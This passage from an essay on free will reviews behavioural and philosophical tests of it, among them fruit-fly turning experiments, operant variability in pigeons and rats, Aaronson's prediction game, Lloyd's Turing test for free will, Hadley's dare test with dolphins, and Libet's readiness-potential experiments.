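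Martin Heisenberg, a German neurobiologist, defended a version of the model in a 2009 essay in Nature. Information Philosopher, a website about free will, reproduces his example of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims forward when it rotates its flagella one way and tumbles to face a random direction when it rotates them the other way. As it swims, it tends to keep going if it senses that conditions are improving, and tumbles again if they aren't. It finds food through this combination of chance and rule.

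Heisenberg thought that animal brains do something similar with options for action, continually activating and discarding them and evaluating what might follow. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported at the time that he counted behaviour as free if it was self-initiated and adaptive. He did not require the creature to be conscious of deciding. A bacterium arguably meets that standard, though it is far simpler than the flies Heisenberg studied, and no one would think of praising or blaming either.

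The philosopher Etienne Vermeersch (2009), in *Free will: emotions and consciousness could contribute*, replied that linking free will to an absence of determinism risks confusing the concept. He imagined three schoolgirls shown the proof of Pythagoras's theorem. One has a talent for mathematics, another is weak at it and accepts what she is told, and the third is average but makes capricious decisions. The capricious girl is the hardest to predict, but the talented girl seems to have the most control over what she believes, even though a sound proof leaves her only one conclusion.

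### The fly in the white drum

The most detailed evidence for spontaneous behaviour in a small brain comes from *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (Maye, Hsieh, Brembs and colleagues, 2007), which examines why animals behave variably even when an experimenter keeps conditions constant. One explanation is that the brain turns inputs into outputs and the leftover variation is noise. Another is that the brain contains a mechanism that generates the variation.

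Researchers glued each fruit fly to a small copper hook and suspended it in the middle of an evenly backlit drum 58 millimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't turn, and a meter recorded how hard it tried to twist left or right. Fruit flies in free flight go fairly straight and then turn abruptly. In a tethered fly, these turns show up as brief spikes in the twisting force. The researchers recorded each fly for 30 minutes and measured the intervals between spikes.

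Each of three groups had 13 flies. The first group faced a blank white wall that never moved, so nothing they did changed what they saw. The second faced a wall with a single black stripe, and a computer rotated the drum in response to their twisting, which let them steer towards or away from the stripe. The third group could also rotate the drum, but its wall had an even pattern with nothing to aim at.

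The flies facing the blank wall kept turning throughout. Maye and colleagues tested whether noise could account for the timing of these turns, trying several kinds of noise in order of complexity.

The researchers first compared the flies' turns with a Poisson process, in which a turn is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The chance of an interval longer than *t* seconds is then e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of turns per second. For a fly that averages one turn a second, about one interval in 150 should last more than five seconds, and about one in 22,000 more than ten. The real flies in all three groups had far too many long intervals, which ruled out noise with a constant rate. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

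But the rate might fluctuate. A fly could be restless for a while and then calm, but still turn at random within each period. This is a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate itself varies randomly. The researchers simulated one, and its intervals had a heavy tail much like the flies'. In both the simulation and the two groups with no landmark, the frequency of intervals of length *l* fell roughly in proportion to *l*^(−*μ*), with *μ* between 1 and 3. If *μ* is 2, for example, intervals of 20 seconds are a quarter as common as intervals of 10 seconds. The distribution alone therefore could not distinguish the flies from a Cox process.

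Maye and colleagues examined the order of the intervals between turns. They shuffled each fly's intervals a thousand times, which kept the number of intervals of each length but destroyed their sequence. If each interval were independent of those before it, the real sequence should resemble the shuffled ones. This was true of the simulated Cox process but not of the flies, so the timing of the flies' turns depended partly on their earlier turns.

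Some random processes also have a memory of this kind. In a branched Poisson process, each random process in a chain drives the rate of the next. The researchers fitted two versions to the fly data, but neither reproduced how strongly intervals far apart in the record were correlated.

Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each record to forecast the rest. A linear forecast applies one rule to the whole record, while a nonlinear one gives more weight to earlier moments when the fly was behaving much as it is now. The nonlinear forecasts did better, slightly for the intervals and more clearly for the raw twisting force. They concluded that the turns come mainly from a nonlinear process in the brain, with some noise added. They also tried to imitate the flies with a computer model made of three nonlinear units. The model produced a similar nonlinear signature only when they made it unstable,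 and then its behaviour no longer resembled a fly's.

The fly's turns may still be fully determined. For comparison, the researchers used a noisy version of the rule "multiply *x* by 1 − *x*, then by 3.9". Without the noise, the rule involves no chance, but starting *x* at 0.200 gives 0.34 after eleven steps, while starting it at 0.201 gives 0.72. An unstable nonlinear brain could amplify tiny differences in the same way, making its output very hard to predict even if it were fully determined. Maye and colleagues make the same point and describe the process that starts the turns as largely deterministic. Quantum events may be among the tiny differences that a fly's brain amplifies, but Brembs admits that nobody knows how much they contribute or whether they are needed.

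The tests were designed to reject randomness, so passing them is evidence against the idea that flies behave randomly. George Sugihara, a member of the team, told Live Science's *Farfetched?* that behaviour between the random and the determined could be the biological foundation of what people experience as free will. That is possible, but the experiment measured only when flies turned, not whether they had any preference about it.

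*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) reanalysed the flies' left and right turns with a different measure, algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a sequence. A thousand alternations of left and right have a very short program ("repeat LR a thousand times"), whereas the shortest program for a typical record of coin tosses is about as long as the record itself. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so Zenil and colleagues estimated it by running a vast number of very small programs and counting how often each short sequence came out.

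The flies facing the blank wall were the furthest from random. Their sequences also had the greatest logical depth, a related measure of how much computation it takes to reproduce a sequence from a short description. This supports the original conclusion that the turns aren't just noise. The analysis can't show that any sequence is truly random, because someone might later find a shorter program that produces it.

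### Rewarding animals for varying

Flies facing a blank wall vary their behaviour without any reward. The psychologist Allen Neuringer studied whether animals can learn to vary. *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, by Neuringer and Jensen, describes an experiment that Neuringer and Suzanne Page published in 1985. On each trial, a pigeon made eight pecks across two keys, which allowed 256 possible sequences, and received food only if its sequence differed from each of its previous five. The pigeons learned to vary their pecks enough to earn food on most trials.

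Page and Neuringer tested whether the pigeons varied only because they sometimes went without food, which is known to make animals try other things. They gave the same birds food on the same trials as before, whatever they pecked, and the birds now tended to peck the same key repeatedly. In another experiment, the birds learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red. When the experimenters swapped the colours, the birds' behaviour reversed.

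Neuringer calls this operant variability, meaning variability that an animal adjusts according to its consequences, much as a rat learns how hard to press a lever. Experimenters usually measure it by entropy, which in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the proportion of choices of each kind. A pigeon that pecks LLLLLLLL has an entropy of 0. Six lefts and two rights give 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. Four of each give 1 bit, the maximum for two keys.

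The sequence LRLRLRLR also scores 1 bit, though its pattern is obvious. Counting pairs instead of single pecks can detect the pattern. Split into pairs, this sequence is LR four times, so its entropy is 0 bits. LLRLRRLR also has four Ls and four Rs, but it splits into LL, RL, RR and LR, each once, which gives 2 bits, the maximum for pairs. A real experiment needs many more than eight pecks, and may need longer blocks to detect longer patterns.

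High entropy in an animal's behaviour does not show that the animal controls it. In *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, rats of a strain that researchers use to model attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at first chose where to poke their noses with higher entropy than control rats did, but that is no reason to conclude that they had more free will.

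The pigeons might remember their recent sequences and avoid them, or they might peck more or less at random. Page and Neuringer compared these explanations by changing the length of the sequences while requiring each to differ from the last three. Remembering should get harder as sequences get longer, but random pecking should succeed more often because there are more possible sequences. Its chance of success is (15/16)³, or 82 per cent, with four pecks, 95 per cent with six and 99 per cent with eight. The pigeons also did better with longer sequences.

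Rats gave similar results when experimenters made it harder for them to remember. Enforced pauses between presses, or a dose of alcohol, made them worse at repeating the fixed sequence LLRR. When the rats had to vary their sequences, the pauses improved their performance and the alcohol made no difference.

Neuringer concluded that animals have some internal source of randomness. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* traces how he and his colleagues developed this idea, at first as an inborn "variability generator". Other behavioural psychologists doubt that reward acts on variability itself. The schedule withholds food for whatever the pigeon has done recently, so it may only weaken each sequence in turn until the pigeon switches to another. On both accounts the pigeon varies its behaviour when varying brings food, but on the critics' account it has not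 learned a rule as general as "be unpredictable".

When experimenters ask people to respond randomly, statistical tests easily distinguish the results from random sequences. Neuringer found in 1986 that students could learn to pass ten such tests at once, but only with feedback over many sessions and tens of thousands of responses.

### Playing against an opponent

Variable behaviour is useful against a competitor. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player with a habit will lose to an opponent who detects it, so the safest strategy is to choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability.

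In a 2004 study, Daeyeol Lee and colleagues had rhesus monkeys play a version of this game against a computer by looking at one of two targets. When the computer chose at random, the monkeys had nothing to gain by varying their choices, and they strongly favoured one target. When the computer exploited patterns in their past choices, they chose more evenly between the targets, but still tended to repeat a winning choice and switch after a losing one. When the computer exploited that habit too, their choices became close to random.

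Zenil and colleagues describe a similar contest that Gowan Tervo and colleagues (2014) ran with rats. A rat chose the left or right hole and got a reward if a computer failed to predict its choice. One program looked for biases in the rat's choices, including its choices after particular runs of up to three moves, and used a bias only when it was statistically clear. A second did the same without requiring clear evidence. A third used machine learning to combine many weak trends into one strong prediction. The rats beat the weaker programs with simple patterns that those programs did not predict. Against the strongest, they gave up on strategy and chose almost at random.

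Tervo's team found that the rats in this state ignored whether their recent choices had been rewarded. The team could also switch rats in and out of it by altering the supply of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This is some of the best evidence that a brain can turn its own variability up and down. Zenil and colleagues doubt that the rats' choices were truly random even then, and think it more likely that the rats kept track of their recent moves to look random.

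People do something similar. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people playing a competitive game tended to choose more randomly after a loss, and the more they did this, the worse they performed. Choosing randomly may still be a sensible fallback, because it prevents a strong opponent from exploiting them. The ability to vary under pressure therefore doesn't separate people from rats, which if anything used it better.

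### Which choosers look voluntary

Neuringer and his colleague Greg Jensen based a definition of voluntary action on these findings. They hold that voluntary acts aim at rewarding consequences, and that those consequences shape both what the creature does and how predictably it does it. Stopping at a red light can be voluntary even though it is easy to predict, because the driver could become less predictable if there were a reason to. The definition excludes bacteria, whose tumbling is a fixed reaction to their surroundings, but includes pigeons, rats and fish.

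To test whether this is what people mean by "voluntary", the psychologists showed participants dots on a screen that chose repeatedly among three gambles. A dot changed colour when it won. Simple programs controlled the dots, and the probability that a dot would choose gamble *i* was

*R*ᵢ^*s* / (*R*₁^*s* + *R*₂^*s* + *R*₃^*s*)

where *R*ᵢ is the number of wins it had already had from that gamble and *s* is its sensitivity to them. Suppose a dot has won 50 times on one gamble, 30 on another and 20 on the third. If *s* is 1, it chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If *s* is 0.4, these become about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.28, so its choices are more even and harder to predict. If *s* is greater than 1, it concentrates on the gamble that has paid best.

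Participants thought the dot with *s* equal to 1 looked most like a person choosing voluntarily. Those who knew that every dot was a program gave it the highest ratings, and others who believed that some dots were human players most often picked it as human.

Follow-up experiments ruled out simpler explanations. A dot that always chose the gamble with the next win won far more often but looked less voluntary. A dot that divided its choices in the right proportions but in a fixed, repeating order, such as five of one gamble, two of another and one of the third, also looked less voluntary. When the researchers hid the wins, so that participants couldn't see whether a choice made sense, the least predictable dots looked the most voluntary.

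Neuringer and Jensen anticipate the objection that people could agree about what free will looks like even if it doesn't exist, as they could about Santa Claus. They reply that their theory also rests on how real animals behave. But the study shows only which behaviour leads people to see a will at work, and something with no will can produce that behaviour, since the most convincing "human" was a one-line formula.

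### Randomness and control

The standard objection to all of these proposals is that a random event is no more free than a determined one. Brembs quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making this objection. Brembs replies that chance and law can work together in one process, as they do in evolution, and that brains regulate how much chance they allow. Flies can learn to narrow the range of their turns, so their variability isn't just a malfunction.

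This is a good answer to the claim that variable behaviour must be out of control. It is less clear that the creature controls what it ends up doing. Neuringer and Jensen note that submarine captains in the Second World War sometimes threw dice to decide which way to turn, so the enemy couldn't anticipate them. The captain controlled whether to use the dice and what each number meant, but not which number came up. Similarly, a pigeon facing red keys may control that it varies without controlling which sequence it pecks. In the two-stage model, control comes from the selection. If humans have a kind of freedom that pigeons lack, it is more likely to lie in how they select than in how much they vary.

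Brembs calls the freedom to behave differently in identical circumstances "a necessary but not a sufficient component of free will", and points out that nobody would blame a person for harm caused by convulsions during an epileptic seizure. He thinks responsibility also depends on how far conscious effort can affect a decision.

The same limit applies to tests on people. In the 1960s the biologist Seymour Benzer put fruit flies in a tube with a light at the far end, and some ran to it while others did not. When he retested the two groups separately, the same percentage ran in each. *Predictable or Not* (Wong and Cheng, 2013) reports a similar test in which 105 people in Hong Kong chose twice between a sure gain and a gamble. Their first choice barely predicted their second, since 57 per cent of those who first took the sure gain took it the second time, as did 53 per cent of those who had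 first gambled.

The two choices involved different sums and odds, so some people may have had steady preferences that favoured the gamble in only one of them. Wong and Cheng say that such variation allows for free will but does not show that anybody has it. Even taken at face value, their result does not distinguish people from Benzer's flies.

Variability is also probably not necessary in every case. If an honest cashier always hands back extra change, however much someone offers her to keep it, her choices have zero entropy, but few people would say she lacks free will.

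## Being unpredictable, and defying a prediction

The honest cashier is predictable only about extra change. If somebody could predict everything she did, that might threaten her freedom. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a person would not have free will if a machine could predict them completely. He turned this idea into a test.

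### The prediction game

Aaronson splits free will into two parts. A choice must be free of outside constraint, and the person who makes it must will it. He leaves the second part out of his test because a sceptic could insist, whatever the evidence, that God or an impersonating demon really made the choice. He concentrates on the first part, which he calls freedom, and by which he means a strong kind of unpredictability.

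In Aaronson's test, a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her, and from then on receives a copy of everything she sees and hears. Before she makes each choice, the machine puts a forecast in a sealed envelope, which she opens after choosing. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes another version, from a talk Aaronson gave, in which somebody questions a person and a computer model of that person's brain, and tries to work out which is the human.

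The machine only has to get the probabilities of her choices right. If it gives her a 70 per cent chance of choosing tea, and that is the true chance, it has succeeded even if she chooses coffee. Physicists can't say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the probability that it will decay within the next hour, and Aaronson thinks it would be perverse to call the atom free. She is free in his sense only if no possible machine could get the probabilities of her choices right.

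Economists call uncertainty "Knightian" when nobody can reliably express it as a probability. The name comes from Frank Knight, who wrote about such uncertainty in the 1920s. One example is whether humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, since there is no agreed way to calculate the odds. Uncertainty about whether the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from today isn't Knightian, because almost everyone would give the same odds.

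Aaronson also gives a formal definition. Let *D* be the true probabilities of what a person will do, given what she will see and hear, and let *E* be the machine's forecast. The error is

½ Σ |*E*(*x*) − *D*(*x*)|

where the sum covers every possible behaviour *x*. If the machine forecasts tea at 0.70 and coffee at 0.30, and the true probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, the error is ½(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.04. A class of systems, such as human beings, is "mechanistic" if for any margin of error, however small, some machine could almost certainly get within it after observing a member of the class for long enough. A class is free if it is not mechanistic. Thermostats, digital computers and radioactive atoms all count as mechanistic.

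Nobody can build the scanner, so for now the definition is testable only in principle. Cruder predictions are easy. Aaronson wrote a program that asked people to press the G and H keys in any order they liked, and it used patterns in their earlier presses to guess the next one. It was right about 70 per cent of the time. He doesn't think this threatens anyone's freedom, because advertisers and salespeople have always been able to predict people better than chance. He thinks most people would be only slightly shaken by a machine that predicted what they would eat for dinner and which socks they would choose but kept getting their life-changing decisions wrong.

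### Why copying matters

A machine that predicted a person perfectly would respond to every situation exactly as that person would. Aaronson sees no observation that could distinguish such a machine from a second copy of the person. If people could be copied, a traveller could go to Mars by having a machine scan her on Earth and build a duplicate there, but she would then have to decide whether to let somebody painlessly kill the original. If minds cannot be copied, nobody has to face such strange choices. Aaronson points out that this is a reason to care whether copying is possible, not evidence that it is impossible.

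The best candidate for an obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no procedure can take a particle in an unknown quantum state and produce two particles in that state. Measuring the particle reveals only a little information about its state and destroys the rest. If such states affected people's decisions, a scanner could not copy everything relevant without disturbing it.

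That would not be enough, because the machine might learn the state from its source. If the particles of light reaching the woman's brain come from a laser in the next room, the machine can inspect the laser and calculate the probabilities. For her to stay unpredictable, some of the quantum states that affect her would have to date back to the beginning of the universe and never have depended on anything a machine could have measured harmlessly. Aaronson calls these hypothetical states "freebits". Her brain would also have to amplify them, within seconds or so, enough to change which nerve cells fire.

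Aaronson says he is sceptical of the whole picture, and he doesn't claim that freebits exist. He offers it as the only way he could find to make perfect prediction impossible under known physics. If physicists traced all the relevant states to sources that a machine could measure, the picture would be wrong and people would fail his test.

### The weather and the gerbil

The weather is also hard to predict, but nobody thinks it has free will. Aaronson replies that the weather is probably unpredictable only in the ordinary sense that the outcome is uncertain but its probability can be calculated. Suppose a supercomputer gives a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year, and somebody then releases a butterfly. The butterfly could change whether the storm happens but would hardly change the probability, because the computer has already averaged over a huge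 number of possible histories. A brain might be different, because a nerve cell fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and a tiny change might push one critical cell past it and alter the probability that the person takes a new job.

This contrast is reasonable but not conclusive. A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, and the effect of one cell might average out much as the butterfly's does. If it doesn't, it shouldn't average out in other animals either, because their nerve cells also have thresholds.

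The objection that Aaronson takes most seriously involves a gerbil. He imagines a fully deterministic computer that can hold a conversation as well as a person can. Sensors track a gerbil in a box and send its movements to the computer, which uses them to break ties when two options seem about equally good. The combined system is intelligent and, if gerbils have Knightian unpredictability, the system has it too, so it seems to have whatever capacity for freedom humans have. But if somebody unplugs the sensors, the computer becomes predictable and loses that capacity, although it reasons just as well as before. It is hard to believe that a gerbil, or random events in a nerve cell, could make such a difference.

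Aaronson replies that the gerbil is separable from the computer's thinking. Replacing it with another gerbil, or with a random number generator, wouldn't change the program the computer runs. He regards it as an open question for neuroscience whether the source of unpredictability in a brain could be removed without changing how the person thinks. His reply distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't explain how unpredictability gives anyone more control, even when it is inseparable from their thinking.

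Aaronson can accept this, because he offers unpredictability only as a necessary condition for free will. An animal could meet it as easily as a person. When a blog reader asked whether his dog had free will, Aaronson replied that he would ascribe Knightian unpredictability even to a gerbil, and that he hoped the dog was at least as unpredictable.

Some people deny that free will requires unpredictability. The Scientific American article proposes a "Toddler Test", in which a parent asks a toddler any question and the toddler says no. The answers are completely predictable, but the toddler gives them to exercise its will. Aaronson accepts that many people would call their actions free even if a computer in another room had predicted them all days in advance. He finds it hard to see why, since somebody would then fully understand why those people act as they do.

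### Defying a forecast

The envelope has to stay sealed because a person who sees the forecast can defy it. If the machine tells the woman that she will choose tea, she can order coffee just to prove it wrong. This may feel like a demonstration of free will, but a very simple device can do the same:

1. Read the forecast.
2. If the forecast is "left", go right.
3. If the forecast is "right", go left.

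A device can be built to read a forecast of whether it will choose left or right, and then choose the opposite. If 0 stands for left and 1 for right, the device responds to a forecast *f* by choosing 1 − *f*. The forecast is correct only if *f* = 1 − *f*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The forecaster therefore can't show the device a correct forecast, however much she knows about it.

Forecasting probabilities doesn't help the predictor. Aaronson describes a rule for always doing whichever of two options the predictor considers less likely, with a fixed choice if they are tied. If she gives "right" a probability of 0.9, a device following this rule goes left. It never does anything to which she gave a probability above one half.

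But she knows what the device will do. If she shows it the word "left", it will go right, and she can write "right" on paper and keep it in her pocket. Aaronson makes the same point about people. If Alice could reliably predict Bob's choices and show him the proof afterwards, his view of himself would probably change as much as if she had told him in advance.

Rats could learn to defy forecasts too. An experimenter could put a lamp above each of two holes and reward a rat with food for entering the unlit one. If she then lit the lamp above the hole she expected the rat to enter, a well-trained rat would enter the other one nearly every time. It would only need to associate dark holes with food. People who defy a forecast usually understand that it is about them, and the rat presumably doesn't, but an observer who records only whether the forecast came true will not detect the difference.

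### Lloyd's Turing test

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) uses similar logic to explain why people feel free. Lloyd, a physicist and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a "decider" as anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision. A thermostat is a decider, and so is a dog deciding whether to fight or flee.

He argues that no general method can predict what deciders will do faster than they can do it. Suppose that every decider must answer yes or no within a time limit, and that silence counts as no. Number the deciders and the problems, and put all the answers in a table, which might begin like this:

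| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Suppose a method could predict any entry in the table within the time limit. We could use it to build a new decider, G. On problem 1, G predicts decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. On problem 2, it does the same with decider 2, and so on down the diagonal, so its answers begin no, yes, no.

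Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G also meets the time limit and has its own row in the table. Say it is decider 50. On problem 50, G has to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, which is impossible. So no such method exists, and any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider takes. Lloyd concludes that people generally can't know what they will decide without going through the decision, even if determinism is true. If there is no time limit, a result of Alan Turing's implies that no general method can even tell whether a decider will ever reach a decision.

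The argument is sound, but it rules out only a prediction method that works for every decider and every problem. Many particular decisions are easy to predict. Lloyd describes how he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos every time. His wife always knew he would. Aaronson adds that even where prediction is hard and Bob can't predict himself, Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him.

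Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a decider puts to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partly?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says a decider that answers yes to all four is lying. A thermostat fails because its reasoning is too simple and it can't model itself. A phone's operating system decides which programs run and when, allocates memory to itself and to them, and can simulate other computers. It also has to run its algorithms to find out what it will decide. Lloyd accepts that it seems to meet all the criteria, although it need not be conscious.

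Ordinary adults presumably pass. A dog can't take the test because it lacks the language to understand the questions, but that doesn't show whether it is free. The test also measures only whether a decider is likely to believe itself free. Lloyd acknowledges this, saying that compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will and that incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion.

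### Believing oneself free

Lloyd's test would be more relevant to freedom if believing oneself free were part of being free. In his 1986 book *Freedom and Belief*, the British philosopher Galen Strawson suggested that a creature can't be a free agent in the fullest sense unless it believes it is one. He didn't think the belief was enough, since he also argued that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do.

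This view has some merit. Suppose a man in a room wrongly believes that the door is locked. He could walk out, but he never considers it, so the option is of no use to him. A creature with no idea that anything is up to it might always be in that position. Similarly, a cat that knocks a pawn forward one square hasn't made a chess move, partly because it doesn't think it's playing.

If the condition requires a belief like "I have free will", it probably excludes every other animal. It also excludes infants, which isn't a serious problem for a definition that only has to include typical adults. Children start to acquire such ideas early. In 2015 Tamar Kushnir and colleagues reported that six-year-olds were more likely than four-year-olds to say that people can choose to act against their own desires. But the condition would also wrongly exclude some adults, such as Spinoza, who believed that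 nobody has free will. It would be odd if a person could lose free will by reaching that conclusion.

Strawson's defenders can reply that what matters is how people see themselves when they choose, whatever theory they hold. Even Spinoza must have treated having dinner as up to him. This version of the condition is better, but it is much less clear that animals fail it. A dog that hesitates at a pond and then goes round to the left may also, in some wordless way, treat the route as up to it.

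Nobody has a good test for that attitude in animals. The closest experiments test whether animals recognise what they control. In 2011 Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga reported that chimpanzees could distinguish a cursor they were moving themselves from one that replayed earlier movements. This suggests that chimpanzees have some sense of causing things to happen, but it doesn't show that they think they could have refrained.

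### Responding to a dare

Hadley's challenge test concerns what an agent does, so it may be easier to use on animals. He imagines that a figure in a spacesuit steps out of a rocket, and we want to know whether it is a free agent or a robot. The figure's claim to have free will would prove little, since a programmer could easily make a robot say so. Hadley proposes that we dare it to perform an "exceptional action", such as going close to a fire. This is an action it would otherwise almost never do, because the action has no apparent value to it or would even harm it.

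The evidence is statistical. Suppose a right-handed man picks up a pen with his left hand once in a hundred times. If we challenge him three times to use his left hand and he does so each time, the probability of this happening by chance is (1/100)³, or one in a million, so the challenges have clearly affected what he does.

Hadley then describes a deterministic agent that would pass. It scores each option according to its goals and chooses the one with the highest score. He adds a goal called independence, which the agent satisfies by responding to a challenge. Suppose that writing with the right hand scores 10 and writing with the left scores 2, so the agent normally uses its right. If responding to a challenge is worth 9, a dare to use the left hand raises that option's score to 11, and the agent switches. If it could also challenge itself and record the results, it would learn that it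 can do otherwise. Hadley concludes that somebody could build a computer with free will.

His model shows that a deterministic agent can pass the test, but it also makes the test look too easy. The agent responds to a dare because the dare affects its scores, just as a coin affects the tea-drinking figure at the fairground. An obedient soldier might pass by walking towards a fire because somebody told him to. A sensible woman might refuse because she has nothing to prove, and she would fail, although her refusal seems at least as free as his compliance.

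The test can also give false positives when people see a connection that isn't there. Hadley uses this to explain some superstitions. If people pray for a storm to stop and it soon does, they may conclude that the storm, or a god behind it, chose to respond.

### Dolphins that invent

Hadley says that experimenters could apply such a test to dolphins, and that an animal could recognise a challenge without language. Trainers had already done something similar at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) describes how it began in the early 1960s. The trainers wanted to show the public how they established a new behaviour, so they picked a different one to reward at each of four daily shows. A rough-toothed dolphin called Malia began to supply new behaviours without help. It swam fast, rolled onto its back and coasted across the tank with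 its tail in the air. Over the next few weeks it leapt upside down, swam in corkscrews and drew lines in the silt with its fin.

Karen Pryor and colleagues tried to repeat this with a younger dolphin, Hou, and published the results in 1969. When Hou made a movement that wasn't part of normal swimming, the trainer blew a whistle and gave it a fish. Progress was slow at first. In one early session, the trainer stopped rewarding leaps that had previously earned fish, and Hou repeated the same circuit of leaping and circling 25 times in twelve and a half minutes. On the sixteenth day, it suddenly became very active and did 44 somersaulting flips, along with old behaviours and three others that nobody had seen it do before. The training ended after 33 sessions, by which time Hou's movements had become too complicated for the trainers to describe reliably.

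The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who worked next door, thought that Malia had learned something more abstract than a set of tricks. He called this "deutero-learning", meaning learning about the kind of situation one is in (Guddemi, 2023). Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote Pryor as saying the dolphins had to learn that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable".

They may not have learned this. Holth (2012) re-examined the 1969 report in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and questioned whether the trainers had directly reinforced novelty. Pryor and Chase acknowledge that the plan to reward a new type of response in every session failed, and that the trainers sometimes had to reward old behaviours to keep Hou responding. Hou might have tried new movements simply because the old ones no longer worked, which is how some critics explain Neuringer's pigeons. The sudden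 change on the sixteenth day fits Bateson's account better, but a single case in one dolphin is weak evidence.

Trainers later taught twelve bottlenose dolphins to respond to a hand gesture by performing different behaviours of their own choosing, as *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* describes. Some produced more varied and complex behaviours than others, and several invented new ones. In *Killer whale innovation*, Hill, Weiss and colleagues (2022) studied killer whales that had learned to innovate on request. Smaller-brained animals can manage simpler versions of this task. Pryor and Chase describe budgerigars that earned food by making a call sufficiently different from as many as three previous ones. One bird met the requirement by pecking the wall, but the birds mostly altered and recombined calls they already had.

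The gesture the dolphins are given is rather like a dare to do something different, and they respond to it. But they get fish for doing so, whereas Hadley's exceptional action must have no apparent value to the agent. A stricter experiment would offer less fish for a new behaviour than for a familiar one and see whether the dolphins still responded to the gesture. Even then, they might respond because they enjoy the game, but people also get something out of taking dares, such as looking brave. Hadley's own model agent takes dares because doing so satisfies one of its goals.

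Malia once did something that looks more like an exceptional action. While a trainer was busy at a neighbouring tank, it jumped out of the water, skidded six feet across wet pavement and tapped the trainer on the ankle with its snout. Nobody had asked it to, and leaving the water is risky for a dolphin. It may only have wanted attention, but that may also be why many people take dares.

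## Starting an action and stopping it

Nobody knows what happened in Malia's brain just before Malia jumped out of the tank. Neuroscientists have looked for the moment of decision in people making much simpler movements. Their best-known experiments test the definition that an act is free if a conscious decision starts it. Under a weaker version, an act is also free if the person could still have consciously stopped it.

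The American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet devised the test. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a self-initiated movement. Libet (1999) explains that, on the traditional view of free will, the conscious will to act should appear before the readiness potential or as it begins, and command the brain to act. Haggard and Libet argue that if the intention appears later, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause, so conscious free will cannot exist.

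An intention could result from earlier brain activity and still cause the movement, just as thirst has earlier causes in the body and still makes people drink. Compatibilists expect decisions to have causes, so they should worry only if the intention comes too late to affect the movement.

### Libet's clock

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues asked six students to watch a spot of light that circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the students flicked their right hand or fingers whenever they felt like it, trying to let the urge arise without planning. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. The readiness potential is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial,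 so the researchers averaged the scalp recordings from 40 trials, aligned to the moment the muscle became active.

One student's brain signals were mostly too weak to use. The averages for the other five were roughly as follows:

| Event | Milliseconds before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,000 |
| Readiness potential begins, in series with no planning | 550 |
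| Student reports wanting to move | 200 |
| Student reports actually moving | 85 |

Even without planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention. To check the reports, the researchers gave the students faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students judged the pulses to have come about 50 milliseconds earlier than they did. Correcting for this moves the intention to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous act, or at least prepares to start it, before the person is aware of any decision.

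The times people report for their intentions are open to doubt. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes an experiment in which Hakwan Lau and colleagues stimulated an area at the front of the brain with magnetic pulses 200 milliseconds after people had moved. The people then reported an earlier intention. William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep slightly after each button press, and the longer they delayed it, the later people said they had intended to press. People seem to work out partly in retrospect when they decided.

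Critics also question which decision the experiment timed. *The performance of mind* pointed out in January 2026 that the students had already consciously agreed to move their hands, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Rigoni, Sammicheli and Sartori (2015), in *Looking for the right intention*, similarly object that the task measures when people act and ignores what they choose to do. A court trying a murder case is rarely interested in why the killer moved at one moment and not half a second later. Libet and colleagues themselves said that their evidence did not rule out conscious control of acts that follow deliberation.

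### Noise that reaches a threshold

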